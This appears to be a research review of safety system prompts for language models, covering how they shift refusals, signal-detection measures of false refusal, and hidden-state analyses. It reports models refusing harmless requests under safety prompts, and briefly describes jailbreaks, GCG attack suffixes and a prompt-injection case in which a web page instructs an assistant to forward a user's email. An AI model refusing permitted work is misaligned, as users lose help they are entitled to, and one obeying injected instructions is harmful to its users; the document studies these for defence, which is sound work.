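# Safety prompts for language models, their effect on internal representations, and their resistance to attack

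## What a safety prompt is and how its effects are measured

A safety prompt is text that tells a language model to avoid harmful output. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the text that a developer or operator places before a conversation to set the model's behaviour. Meta published a widely copied example with its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. It describes the model as a respectful and honest assistant, tells it to "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe", and lists kinds of content to leave out, such as racist, toxic or illegal material. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested this prompt, a version cut to its first two sentences, and a similar prompt from the developer Mistral.

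In a deployed product, the safety prompt is often a few lines of a longer prompt. Microsoft's *Safety system messages*, a guide for developers, includes a sample prompt for an electronics shop's customer service assistant. Most of it covers warranties, competitors and the use of bullet points. A few lines tell the assistant not to produce hateful, violent or sexually explicit content, not to request personal information needlessly, and to give abusive customers a set reply.

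### How the prompt reaches the model

A chat model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) and continues it. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, creates this sequence by joining the system message, the user's message and any earlier replies. It also inserts markers to show where each message begins and whose it is.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, gives an example in its guide *Chat templates*. The system message asks for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes out a system marker, the pirate instruction, an end marker, a user marker, the question, another end marker, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, explaining in pirate speech that helicopters are not food.

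A safety prompt works the same way as the pirate instruction. It changes the model's computation on later tokens but not its weights, the numbers set by training. This kind of model computes each position in the sequence from that position and the ones before it, so text at the start can affect how it processes every word the user types. The safety prompt and the user's request are tokens in the same sequence, distinguished only by the markers and any training the developer has done to make the model prioritize the system prompt over the user's messages.

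Templates also differ in the slots they offer. The template for Google's Gemma 2 has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports results for Gemma without a system prompt and for Llama and Qwen models with the opening paragraph of the Llama 2 prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have two slots, a "system" message for information such as the date and the reasoning effort, and a "developer" message for what most people would call the system prompt. Differences in results between models therefore sometimes also reflect differences in the slots used.

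### Why developers use safety prompts

Operators use safety prompts mostly because they take little effort and compute. An operator can write one in an afternoon, without retraining the model or changing its decoding method, and can revise it the next day. The prompt adds some extra tokens to every conversation.

The main alternative to a safety prompt that also needs no retraining is a content filter, a separate program that blocks harmful output after the model produces it. *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions* (Ahmed and Iyer, 2025) compares filters with system prompts for Google's cloud customers. Google's configurable filters cover four categories of harm, while a system prompt lets the operator name any topic, define what counts as nudity in a particular culture, or list exceptions. If "avoid dangerous content" makes the model too cautious, the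 operator can replace it with a narrower instruction, such as a ban on discussing illegal drug use.

Operators want to prevent many different things. The sample prompt in Google Cloud's *System instructions for safety* has twelve headings, ranging from malware and weapons to insults and profanity. A second sample, for an online retailer, also rules out politics, religion and vaccines. Researchers mostly test a narrower range of requests. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) chose behaviours that break laws or norms and that most reasonable people would not want a public model to exhibit. A result on such requests is weak evidence of whether a retailer's chatbot will avoid politics.

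Microsoft and Google Cloud both recommend safety prompts as one layer of protection among several. Google Cloud claims that well-written instructions often work better than filters for producing safe output, but it gives no figures. It also acknowledges in its safety overview that motivated attackers may still get through. Microsoft warns that attackers can bypass system messages and that broad or strict ones make a model less useful.

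### Two errors, and why both need reporting

A model can fail by complying with a harmful request (giving the help the user asked for) or by refusing a harmless one (a false refusal). Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, once without a safety prompt and once with each of two candidate prompts. The counts below are invented.

| Condition | Harmful requests complied with | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
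|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 30 | 5 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Prompt A | 10 | 20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Prompt B | 10 | 5 | 2.93 | 0.18 |

Prompts A and B look equally good if a tester reports only the first column, but A quadruples the false refusals, and an operator with mostly harmless traffic might well be better off with no safety prompt. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero in the first column. As Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) write in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Conversely, a model that complies with everything does perfectly on a test made only of harmless requests, as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) point out in *XSTest*.

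The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones that it refuses. Then

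$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 5% becomes −1.64. Discriminability, d′, is higher when refusals fall on the right requests. The response criterion, c, measures reluctance to refuse, so lower values mean more refusals of both kinds.

In the table, prompt A barely changes d′ but sharply lowers c, so the model refuses more requests without getting better at telling harmful ones from harmless ones. Prompt B raises d′, which is what a developer wants. Experiments have found that real safety prompts increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so prompt A is a plausible case.

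Measuring these effects requires deciding what counts as a refusal, which can be difficult. Some replies, for example, refuse and then answer anyway. Röttger and colleagues labelled replies by hand and kept "partial refusal" as its own category. Zheng and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I cannot" in replies to harmless requests. They found that this failed on harmful requests, because models refuse those in too many different ways or open with a refusal and then help, so they classified those replies with LlamaGuard, a Meta model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Gupta and Tanwisuth count a clarifying question as a non-refusal, although many evaluations score it as a refusal.

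The measured failure rate also depends on how failures are counted. A model's reply to the same request can vary between runs, so Zheng and colleagues drew 20 replies per request and reported the percentage of requests with at least one failure. When Vicuna, an open model, was given harmful requests without a safety prompt, it complied in 59 of 2,000 replies, about 3%, but 21% of the requests got at least one compliant reply. A per-reply rate from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a per-request rate from another.

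### Hidden states and how researchers look at them

Researchers count refusals to measure how a safety prompt changes a model's behavior, and they examine hidden states to see how it changes the computation behind that behavior. A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, often thousands long, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The next layer computes new hidden states from these, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state.

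Such a list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A researcher can record the hidden state at the last token of the input, just before the model starts its reply, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, then add a safety prompt to each request and record the hidden states again. Comparing the two sets of 200 points shows whether the harmful and harmless requests sit in different regions and which way the safety prompt moves them. Zheng and colleagues used the last input token's hidden state at the top layer, on the intuition that it gathers information about how the model has interpreted the request and how it will respond.

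Nobody can look at thousands of dimensions, so the usual first step is principal component analysis (PCA). Imagine turning the cloud around and photographing it from the angle at which it looks most spread out. The photograph is flat, and its two axes are the two directions along which the points vary most. In symbols, PCA maps a hidden state x to

$$g(x) = V^{\top}(x - a)$$

where a is the centre of the cloud and the columns of V are the chosen directions. PCA never sees the labels "harmful" and "harmless". If the two groups separate in the picture, their difference is among the largest in that particular set of points. If they do not, they may still separate along some direction that the photograph flattened.

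Logistic regression does use the labels. It looks for the straight line that best divides the two groups on the photograph, and gives each point a score

$$f(x) = w^{\top} g(x) + b$$

which a standard S-shaped function turns into a probability between 0 and 1. The line runs where the score is zero. The vector w is an arrow at right angles to the line, and it points towards the side where the probability is higher.

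The direction w depends on how the points are labeled. Labeling them by whether the request is harmful gives a harmfulness direction, while labeling them by how often the model refused gives a refusal direction. The two directions may differ, and much of the later research concerns this difference.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to test what information they carry. It is usually a logistic regression, often trained on all the numbers in the hidden state rather than on a PCA projection. The researcher has to test it on requests that were not in the training data, because with thousands of numbers per point, a classifier can separate almost any two small groups. Even a good probe shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it to decide whether to refuse, researchers have to change the hidden states and observe the output.

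### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and adaptive attacks

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse, for instance by wrapping the request in a role-play. Microsoft (2024) uses the word more broadly, for any technique that makes a system's guardrails fail. Under this definition, prompt injection can be part of a jailbreak.

Prompt injection is better treated separately. The attacker is usually a third party, and the user is the victim. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email. Forwarding email is an ordinary request, so a prompt to avoid toxic or illegal content has no obvious bearing on it. The problem is that the instruction came from the web page and not from the user. Prompts against injection are therefore worded differently. One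 of the prompts that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested tells the model not to follow instructions inside quoted text.

The usual measure for either kind of attack is the attack success rate, which Mazeika and colleagues define as the percentage of test cases that elicit the unwanted behaviour. Other studies count individual attempts, or count a case as a success for the attacker if any of several attempts works. The rate can also depend on how many tokens the model generates before scoring. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing this number could change the rate by up to 30% with the phrase-matching scorers used in earlier studies, and they fixed it at 512.

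The most important difference between tests of a safety prompt is whether the attacks are adapted to it. With a fixed attack set, the tester collects attacks beforehand and runs the same ones against every defence. Zheng and colleagues tested jailbreaks this way, using attack suffixes made with GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of text that overcomes its refusals. They reused suffixes optimised on Llama 2 for all eight of their models and added the safety prompts afterwards. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the particular defence under test, by rerunning the search with the safety prompt in place or by reading the refusals and rewriting the request until the model complies.

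Fixed sets of attacks make tests repeatable and allow systems to be compared on the same attacks. But a low success rate shows only that the defence stops most of those attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the defence could succeed more often. Results on a public set are even less informative, because developers can train against it. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret partly for that reason, although they also use a fixed set of known techniques.

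### Test sets that recur

Most of the experiments use the same few benchmarks. Of those that measure refusals, only XSTest has both harmful and harmless requests. The details of AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and AlpacaEval come from Zheng and colleagues, and those of AgentDojo come from Maple and colleagues.

- AdvBench: 520 harmful behaviours phrased as commands, of which many studies use only the first 100.
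- MaliciousInstruct: 100 harmful questions that cover ten kinds of intent, among them theft, sabotage and defamation.
- HarmBench: 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 that involve an image, in categories from cybercrime to copyright.
- XSTest: 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful counterparts that differ by small edits.
- AlpacaEval: harmless instructions for checking general usefulness, where a judge model compares each reply with one from an older OpenAI model and the score is the share of wins.
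- AgentDojo: a test environment for prompt-injection attacks, and defences against them, on agents, meaning models that act through software tools.

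## Experiments that compare behaviour with and without a safety prompt

The simplest experiment on a safety prompt is to send a model the same requests with and without the prompt and count the refusals. Zheng and colleagues did this with eight open chat models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2, Code Llama, Vicuna, Orca-2 and early models from Mistral and OpenChat. Because the models are old, their failure rates are a poor guide to current models. The study is still a good place to start because its harmful and harmless requests are closely matched and it gives the raw counts behind its percentages, so anyone can reanalyse them.

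### Paired questions, eight models and three prompts

If the harmful requests in a test were all commands and the harmless ones all questions, a model could tell them apart by their form. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, for a verb and two "How to" questions using it, one harmful and one harmless. For "capture", it wrote a question about forcing someone into captivity and another about taking photographs on a family trip. For "dispose", it wrote one about evidence of a crime and one about recycling.

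They dropped every pair whose harmless question GPT-3.5 Turbo refused and checked the rest by hand. One of the rejected "harmless" questions was how to smuggle important documents past a security checkpoint. They then sampled pairs of similar length, which left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. The filtering gives clean labels but removes the borderline questions that models are most likely to refuse by mistake, so false refusal rates are probably lower on this set than on borderline requests.

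Each model answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three. Besides its list of content to avoid, the full Llama 2 prompt has a paragraph about nonsensical questions and false information. The short version drops both, so it tells the model to be safe without saying what that means. The Mistral prompt falls in between, with a brief list of content to avoid. These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of questions on which at least one of the 20 replies failed:

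| Model | Harmful, no prompt | Harmful, Llama 2 prompt | Harmful, Mistral prompt | Harmful, short prompt | Harmless, no prompt | Harmless, Llama 2 prompt | Harmless, Mistral prompt | Harmless, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 | 11 | 10 |
| Code Llama | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Vicuna | 21 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 31 | 55 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
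| OpenChat-3.5 | 67 | 12 | 21 | 29 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Compliance rates are lower when counted per reply. With the short prompt, Mistral 7B v0.1 complied in 23% of its replies to harmful questions, compared with 55% in the table. The 55% figure is closer to what a persistent user could get by asking again.

The effect of a safety prompt depends heavily on the model. Meta had trained Llama 2 extensively for safety, and it refused every harmful question every time even without a prompt. Adding one only raised false refusals, from 4% of questions to 21%. OpenChat-3.5, which had much less safety training, refused far more harmful questions with the prompt than without it, with almost no increase in false refusals.

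The safety prompt's effect also depends on the test. On AdvBench, whose harmful requests are commands, the Llama 2 prompt lowered average compliance across the eight models from 49.4% to 10.3%. With this prompt, Mistral 7B v0.1's compliance fell only from 86% to 62% on AdvBench, compared with a fall from 65% to 20% on the "How to" questions.

Zheng and colleagues also checked general usefulness on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. With the Llama 2 prompt, the average win rate across models fell from 65.9% to 62.5%. With so few instructions, a difference of a few points on any one model could be chance. Llama 2's own win rate fell from 66% to 47%, which is less likely to be chance, so the prompt apparently made that model's answers to ordinary requests worse.

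### Harmless requests that sound harmful

XSTest is a harder test of false refusal than recycling questions, because its harmless requests use words that usually signal harm. Röttger and colleagues ran it on the largest Llama 2 chat model, which fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless requests with Meta's system prompt and 14% without it. Partial refusals fell less, from 21.6% with the prompt to 15.6% without it. Even without the prompt, the model behaved erratically, explaining how to build a weapon in Minecraft but refusing to help someone beat their partner at checkers. Meta stopped recommending the prompt as a default after an early version of these results and other criticism.

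Without a safety prompt, Mistral 7B v0.1 fully refused only 2 of the 250 harmless requests (0.8%), but it also complied with clearly harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues told Mistral, which then supplied a guardrail prompt. With that prompt, the model fully refused 9.6% of the harmless requests and partially refused another 9.2%.

Zheng and colleagues tested the same model with a slightly modified version of Mistral's official prompt, and it never refused a harmless "How to" question in 2,000 replies. Some of this gap may come from scoring, since one team labelled replies by hand and the other searched for stock phrases, but the difference in questions surely accounts for much of it. A safety prompt can appear to cause no unnecessary refusals when tested on easy harmless requests, yet cause them on harmless requests that share vocabulary with harmful ones.

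Later work has mostly used larger sets of such requests. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that models might still refuse, and kept the 80,000 that a panel of three other models judged safe. They also evaluated defences against jailbreaks, and report that many stop attacks but significantly raise false refusals. The defences they discuss include Self-Reminder, which adds a reminder, similar to a safety prompt, to the user's request.

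In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, four system prompts: one that put helpfulness before safety, one that balanced the two, one that put safety first, and the sentence in the paper's title. Prompts that emphasised safety raised false refusals on three test sets. Even the direct instruction to refuse did not make the model refuse everything.

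Qi and colleagues also looked at the probabilities of possible first words in the model's response, in a case where "kill" referred to a video game. "I", which opened the refusal, had a probability of 60.8%, and "Sure" had 0.41%. They conclude that the model recognises the alternative but fails to select it. A probability of 0.41% seems weak evidence for that. The more modest reading is that the text of the system prompt can raise or lower the probability of refusal.

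It is also hard to lower false refusals by asking. As a baseline for their own method, Qi and colleagues tested an existing prompting technique by Ray and Bhalani, designed to reduce exaggerated caution. These are the percentages of harmless requests refused:

| Model | XSTest, no prompt | XSTest, with prompt | OR-Bench, no prompt | OR-Bench, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5.2 | 14.8 | 67.2 | 93.0 |
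| Gemma 2 9B | 17.6 | 12.0 | 78.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 | 6.0 | 30.6 | 53.8 |

The prompt slightly improved Gemma's results on these two sets but worsened those of the other two models. With the prompt, Llama 3 refused nearly everything in OR-Bench. An operator who adds a sentence against over-caution can't assume that it will make the model less cautious.

### Thirteen models and 72 system prompts

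Gupta and Tanwisuth measured discriminability (d′) and the response criterion (c) under many system prompts to find out which of the two a prompt changes.

The prompts fall into eight families, each of which gives the model a different priority: answering directly, refusing, asking when the request is unclear, offering safe alternatives, relying on evidence, following higher-ranking instructions, distrusting quoted text, or treating harmful text as material to analyse.

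Each family has prompts at three levels of clarity. A vague prompt from the refusal family is "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit one specifies which requests to refuse, such as those that directly seek illegal or abusive actions. The third level adds a fallback for uncertain cases. Each family has three wordings at each level, which makes 72 prompts in total.

Ten open models received 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest under every prompt, 600 of them harmful and 250 harmless. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each for this analysis, because of the cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings, calculated d′ and c for each combination of model, family and clarity level, and fitted a linear model to the 312 resulting values of each measure:

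$$y_{mpk} = \beta_0 + \alpha_m + \gamma_p + \delta_k + \epsilon_{mpk}$$

Here y is either d′ or c, and the next terms are a baseline and the separate contributions of the model m, the prompt family p and the clarity level k. The last term is whatever these leave unexplained. Gupta and Tanwisuth give the size of each effect as a partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{E}{E + R}$$

where E is the variation that the factor explains and R is the variation that the whole model leaves unexplained. A value of 0 means that the factor explains none of the variation left over by the other factors, and 1 means that it explains all of it.

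| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on response criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity | .014 (not significant) | .188 |

The choice of prompt family had a much larger effect on how readily models refused than on how well their refusals tracked harm. Mean c was 0.553 under the prompts to answer directly and 0.302 under the prompts to refuse, and it was lower under the prompts to refuse for all 13 models. Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, with mean c falling from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 over the three levels of clarity. Mean d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

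These numbers are easier to judge as refusal rates. Rearranging the formulas for d′ and c gives

$$H = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-d'/2 - c)$$

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve back into a share. With d′ held at 2.37, moving c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and false refusals from about 4% to 7%. That is a real change, but a modest one for a switch from "answer directly" to "refuse".

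Gupta and Tanwisuth give refusing by default when unsure as an example of the third level of clarity. Yet the prompts they list at that level of the refusal family tell the model to ask a question when intent is unclear, and one warns against refusing harmless analysis. Averaged over the families, models still refused more at this level. Perhaps more text about harm makes refusal more likely even when some of that text discourages it, though the experiment was not designed to test this.

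The study's main analysis leaves out the condition with no system prompt, so it compares prompts with one another and does not measure the effect of adding one. Most of the eight prompt families are also not safety prompts in the usual sense.

The evidence on the three proprietary models is limited. Of the 28 requests that all 13 models received, only 8 were harmful, which gives 24 replies to harmful requests per condition across the three wordings. With so few replies, the standard correction for perfect scores caps d′ at about 4.45, so a very good model's score has little room to rise. The overall pattern still holds for the ten open models alone, where prompt family has an effect of .360 on c and .063 on d′.

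Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored the replies by labelling each one without seeing the request. One human rater checked 105 replies, all from the proprietary models, and agreed with Llama's label on 72 of them (68.6%). Most of the disagreement was over "safe help", meaning replies that withhold something harmful and offer an alternative. The rater gave 27 replies this label, and Llama gave it to only 5 of those.

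This matters less for d′ and c, because the signal detection analysis depends only on whether a reply is a refusal. The published breakdown of disagreements implies that the two agreed on this for nearly nine replies in ten.

Safe help also counts as a failure to refuse, so a low H in this study does not always mean that the model gave harmful help. A model that declines to explain how to hurt someone and offers a crisis line instead lowers H, just as a model that complies does. Prompts often produce such changes. The safe-help prompts raised the share of safe-help replies from 2.8% to 6.8%, and the clarification prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%.

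The choice of model has by far the largest effect in the analysis, which fits with audits that vary the model and keep the prompt fixed. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models without system prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, so safer models usually refused more harmless requests too.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between false refusals and harmful compliance across 21 open models. They used different models and counted a reply as a failure only if its content was unsafe, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. But their results for individual models show that fewer false refusals don't always come with more harmful compliance. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata, an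 Indian model of the same size, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

### Signal detection applied to the 2024 counts

Zheng and colleagues did include a condition without a prompt, and their counts are detailed enough to calculate d′ and c for it. The one complication is that some models never refused a harmless question. A rate of zero has no finite position on the bell curve, so Gupta and Tanwisuth use a log-linear correction, as does *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), a study of models predicting their own refusals. It adds half a refusal to each count and one reply to each total:

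$$H = \frac{h + 0.5}{n_{\text{harmful}} + 1}, \qquad F = \frac{f + 0.5}{n_{\text{harmless}} + 1}$$

where h and f are the numbers of harmful and harmless requests refused. Without a prompt, Vicuna refused harmful questions in 1,941 of 2,000 replies and harmless ones in 5 of 2,000. So H is 1941.5/2001, or 0.970, and F is 5.5/2001, or 0.0027. Their positions on the bell curve are 1.88 and −2.78, which gives a d′ of about 4.7 and a c of 0.45. With the Llama 2 prompt the counts become 1,994 and 48, and the positions 2.72 and −1.97. Now d′ is still about 4.7, and c is −0.37. The prompt made Vicuna refuse more of everything, and its refusals separated the two kinds of question no better than before.

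The same calculation for all eight models, with the Llama 2 prompt added, gives a less uniform picture:

| Model | Replies complying with harmful questions | Replies refusing harmless questions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0 → 0 | 54 → 112 | 5.4 → 5.1 | −0.78 → −0.95 |
| Code Llama | 7 → 1 | 23 → 105 | 4.9 → 4.8 | −0.20 → −0.78 |
| Vicuna | 59 → 6 | 5 → 48 | 4.7 → 4.7 | 0.45 → −0.37 |
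| Orca-2 | 330 → 2 | 0 → 20 | 4.5 → 5.3 | 1.25 → −0.35 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 1,047 → 47 | 0 → 9 | 3.4 → 4.6 | 1.77 → 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 207 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 4.7 → 6.3 | 1.11 → −0.35 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 959 → 15 | 0 → 2 | 3.5 → 5.4 | 1.71 → 0.30 |
| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 380 → 3 | 0 → 1 | 4.4 → 6.1 | 1.30 → 0.13 |

The criterion falls for all eight models, as expected, but d′ also rises by 0.9 or more for five of them. On these questions, the prompt removed nearly all of OpenChat-3.5's harmful replies while causing two false refusals in 2,000. The prompt therefore seems to have done more than make the model more willing to refuse.

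One reason for caution is that the five models whose d′ rises are the same five that never refused a harmless question without the prompt. Their starting d′ therefore depends on the correction, which treats zero refusals as a rate of about 1 in 4,000. If OpenChat-3.5's true rate was 1 in 100,000, its d′ started at 4.3 and rose by 1.1 rather than 1.9. The gain would disappear only if the rate were around 1 in 30 million, so the correction alone is unlikely to explain it. Another reason is that the 2,000 replies come from only 100 questions, which makes them weaker evidence than 2,000 independent replies. All 54 of Llama 2's false refusals without a prompt came from four questions.

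A deeper problem is that the usual formulas for d′ assume that both groups of requests have the same spread. Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence for refusing, and that the model refuses when this evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, explains that d′ is the distance between the two groups in units of their spread.

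If the harmless questions vary more than the harmful ones, lowering the threshold raises the calculated d′ even though the evidence hasn't changed. With a starting false refusal rate of 1 in 100,000 and nearly twice as much spread for harmless questions as for harmful ones, a lower threshold alone would account for OpenChat-3.5's results. Two points per model aren't enough to rule this out. That would take refusal rates at many thresholds, on questions hard enough to keep those rates away from 0 and 1.

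Prompts can also lower d′. For Llama 3 on XSTest, the prompt against over-caution that Qi and colleagues tested raised false refusals from 13 to 37 of 250 harmless requests, and compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 2 of 200. The corrected d′ falls from 4.4 to 3.3, while c stays at −0.60. Half of the fall in d′ comes from the two harmful requests, which again shows how sensitive d′ is when rates are close to 0% or 100%. These results show no sign of a change in willingness to refuse.

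System prompts change more than the willingness to refuse, though Gupta and Tanwisuth say they affect willingness more than they affect d′. For OpenChat-3.5, d′ is 5.4 with the Llama 2 prompt, 5.1 with the Mistral prompt, 4.8 with the short one and 3.5 with no safety prompt, so having any safety prompt made more difference than which one it was. Gupta and Tanwisuth's 2026 results fit the older counts better than they first appear to, because their analysis compares prompts only with one another.

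Zheng and colleagues nonetheless concluded that safety prompts mainly make refusal more likely and do not improve recognition of harm, because harmful and harmless questions were already far apart in the hidden states without a prompt. This conclusion can be true even if a safety prompt raises d′. A model with little safety training may represent a request as harmful and still comply, and a prompt that makes it act on that representation will raise d′ without improving its recognition of harm.

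## Projections of hidden states into a few dimensions

Zheng and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how safety prompts work, either of which could explain a rise in refusals. According to the recognition hypothesis, a model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones very well without a safety prompt, and the prompt helps it do so. According to the refusal hypothesis, the model already recognises harmful requests but often fails to refuse them, and the prompt makes refusal more likely.

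If the recognition hypothesis is right, the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests should overlap without a safety prompt and separate when one is added. If the refusal hypothesis is right, they should already be separate without the prompt, and adding it should move them towards a region where the model refuses.

### From 800 hidden states to a flat picture

Zheng and colleagues ran each model on their 100 harmful and 100 harmless "How to" questions four times, once without a safety prompt and once with each of three safety prompts, giving eight groups of 100 inputs. For each input, they recorded the hidden state of the last token at the top layer. The model computes scores for the next token from this hidden state with a single linear operation, which makes it more plausible that straight lines and directions in the space are meaningful.

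They then pooled all 800 points and ran PCA on the pool, keeping the first two components.

Running PCA on all eight groups together gives both harmfulness and the presence of a safety prompt a good chance of appearing among the directions of largest variance, because half the points are harmful and three quarters have a safety prompt. PCA on only the 200 inputs without a prompt would find the directions along which the questions differ, but might miss the direction in which a prompt moves them. The eight groups also share the same axes, so their positions can be compared directly.

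The last step was to fit two logistic regressions to the projected points, one to the labels "harmful" and "harmless" and the other to how often the model refused each question. If the model refused a question in 15 of its 20 replies, the target for that point is 0.75. The second regression gives the refusal direction. Its score f is the log-odds of refusal, which corresponds to a refusal probability of 1/(1 + e^(−f)).

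### An invented example

Suppose harmful requests average (0, 2) in a two-dimensional projection, harmless ones average (0, −2), and the refusal logit is x₁ + x₂ − 1. At the harmful mean, the logit is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, which gives a refusal probability of .73. At the harmless mean, the logit is −3 and the probability is .05.

A safety prompt that moves every request by (1.5, 0.5) raises the logit by 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 for both groups, to 3 and −1. The last row of the table shows a different prompt that pushes the groups apart, as the recognition hypothesis predicts.

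| Condition | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Gap | Refusal probability, harmful | Refusal probability, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 4 | .73 | .05 |
| Prompt that shifts both groups | (1.5, 2.5) | (1.5, −1.5) | 4 | .95 | .27 |
| Prompt that separates the groups | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | 6 | .88 | .02 |

The shifting prompt prevents most of the harmful replies, but the gap between the groups is still 4, and the model now refuses more than a quarter of harmless requests. If every request were at its group's mean, discriminability (d′) would stay at 2.29 and the response criterion (c) would fall from 0.53 to −0.53. The separating prompt would raise d′ to 3.28 and lower c only slightly, to 0.46.

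### What the plots showed

The real plots more closely matched the pattern expected if safety prompts shift the hidden states of questions. A straight line could largely separate harmful from harmless questions without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably increase the separation. The three safety prompts moved the hidden states in similar directions. These movements usually had a component along the refusal direction, most clearly for harmful questions. Zheng and colleagues therefore rejected the recognition hypothesis and accepted the refusal hypothesis.

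Later papers sometimes state the result more strongly. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes the prompts as moving both groups "uniformly" along a refusal direction. The original claim is weaker, since a movement can have a component towards refusal and still be mostly in other directions.

The reply counts provide a rough check on whether the shift is equal. With the Llama 2 prompt, the logit of Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 2.3 for both harmful questions (from 3.5 to 5.8) and harmless ones (from −6.0 to −3.7). For Code Llama, it rose by 1.9 and 1.6, respectively.

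Five of the other models never refused a harmless question without a prompt, so their starting logit for harmless questions is unknown. But if it rose by as much as the logit for harmful questions, the expected number of harmless refusals without a prompt is at most 0.2 in 2,000, consistent with the zero that Zheng and colleagues observed. This can't be tested on Llama 2, because it refused every harmful question both with and without a prompt.

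These are the same five models whose d′ rose by 0.9 or more. Their counts are still compatible with an equal shift in logits because logits are based on the logistic curve, which has thicker tails than the bell curve used for d′. The choice of curve matters a great deal when refusal rates are near 0% or 100%, so the rise in d′ is not strong evidence for the recognition hypothesis. The equal shift in logits isn't strong evidence against it either, since each count averages over questions with very different refusal rates. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the choice of system prompt affected c more than d′ across 13 newer models, which fits the refusal hypothesis somewhat better.

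### How much the plots leave out

Each component explains some share of the total variance, meaning how spread out the points are. These are the percentages for the eight models:

| Model | First component | Second | Third | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 7.8 | 54.8 |
| Vicuna | 33.6 | 20.5 | 7.2 | 54.1 |
| Orca-2 | 23.7 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 37.1 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 29.1 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 35.3 |
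| OpenChat-3.5-1210 | 26.4 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 31.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 21.6 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 29.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 25.9 |
| Code Llama | 19.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 23.3 |

Zheng and colleagues use two components because, they say, these explain much more variance than the rest. This is true for Llama 2 and Vicuna, but for Code Llama only the first component stands out, and the second explains barely more than the third.

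Much of the remaining variance presumably comes from the topics of the questions, so a low percentage is not a problem in itself. But a safety prompt could improve separation along a direction that the plot discards. Zheng and colleagues checked the third to sixth components and found that harmful and harmless questions did not separate well there, with or without a safety prompt. However, the first six components still leave two thirds of Code Llama's variance unexamined. A probe trained on the full hidden state, with and without the prompt, would be a better test.

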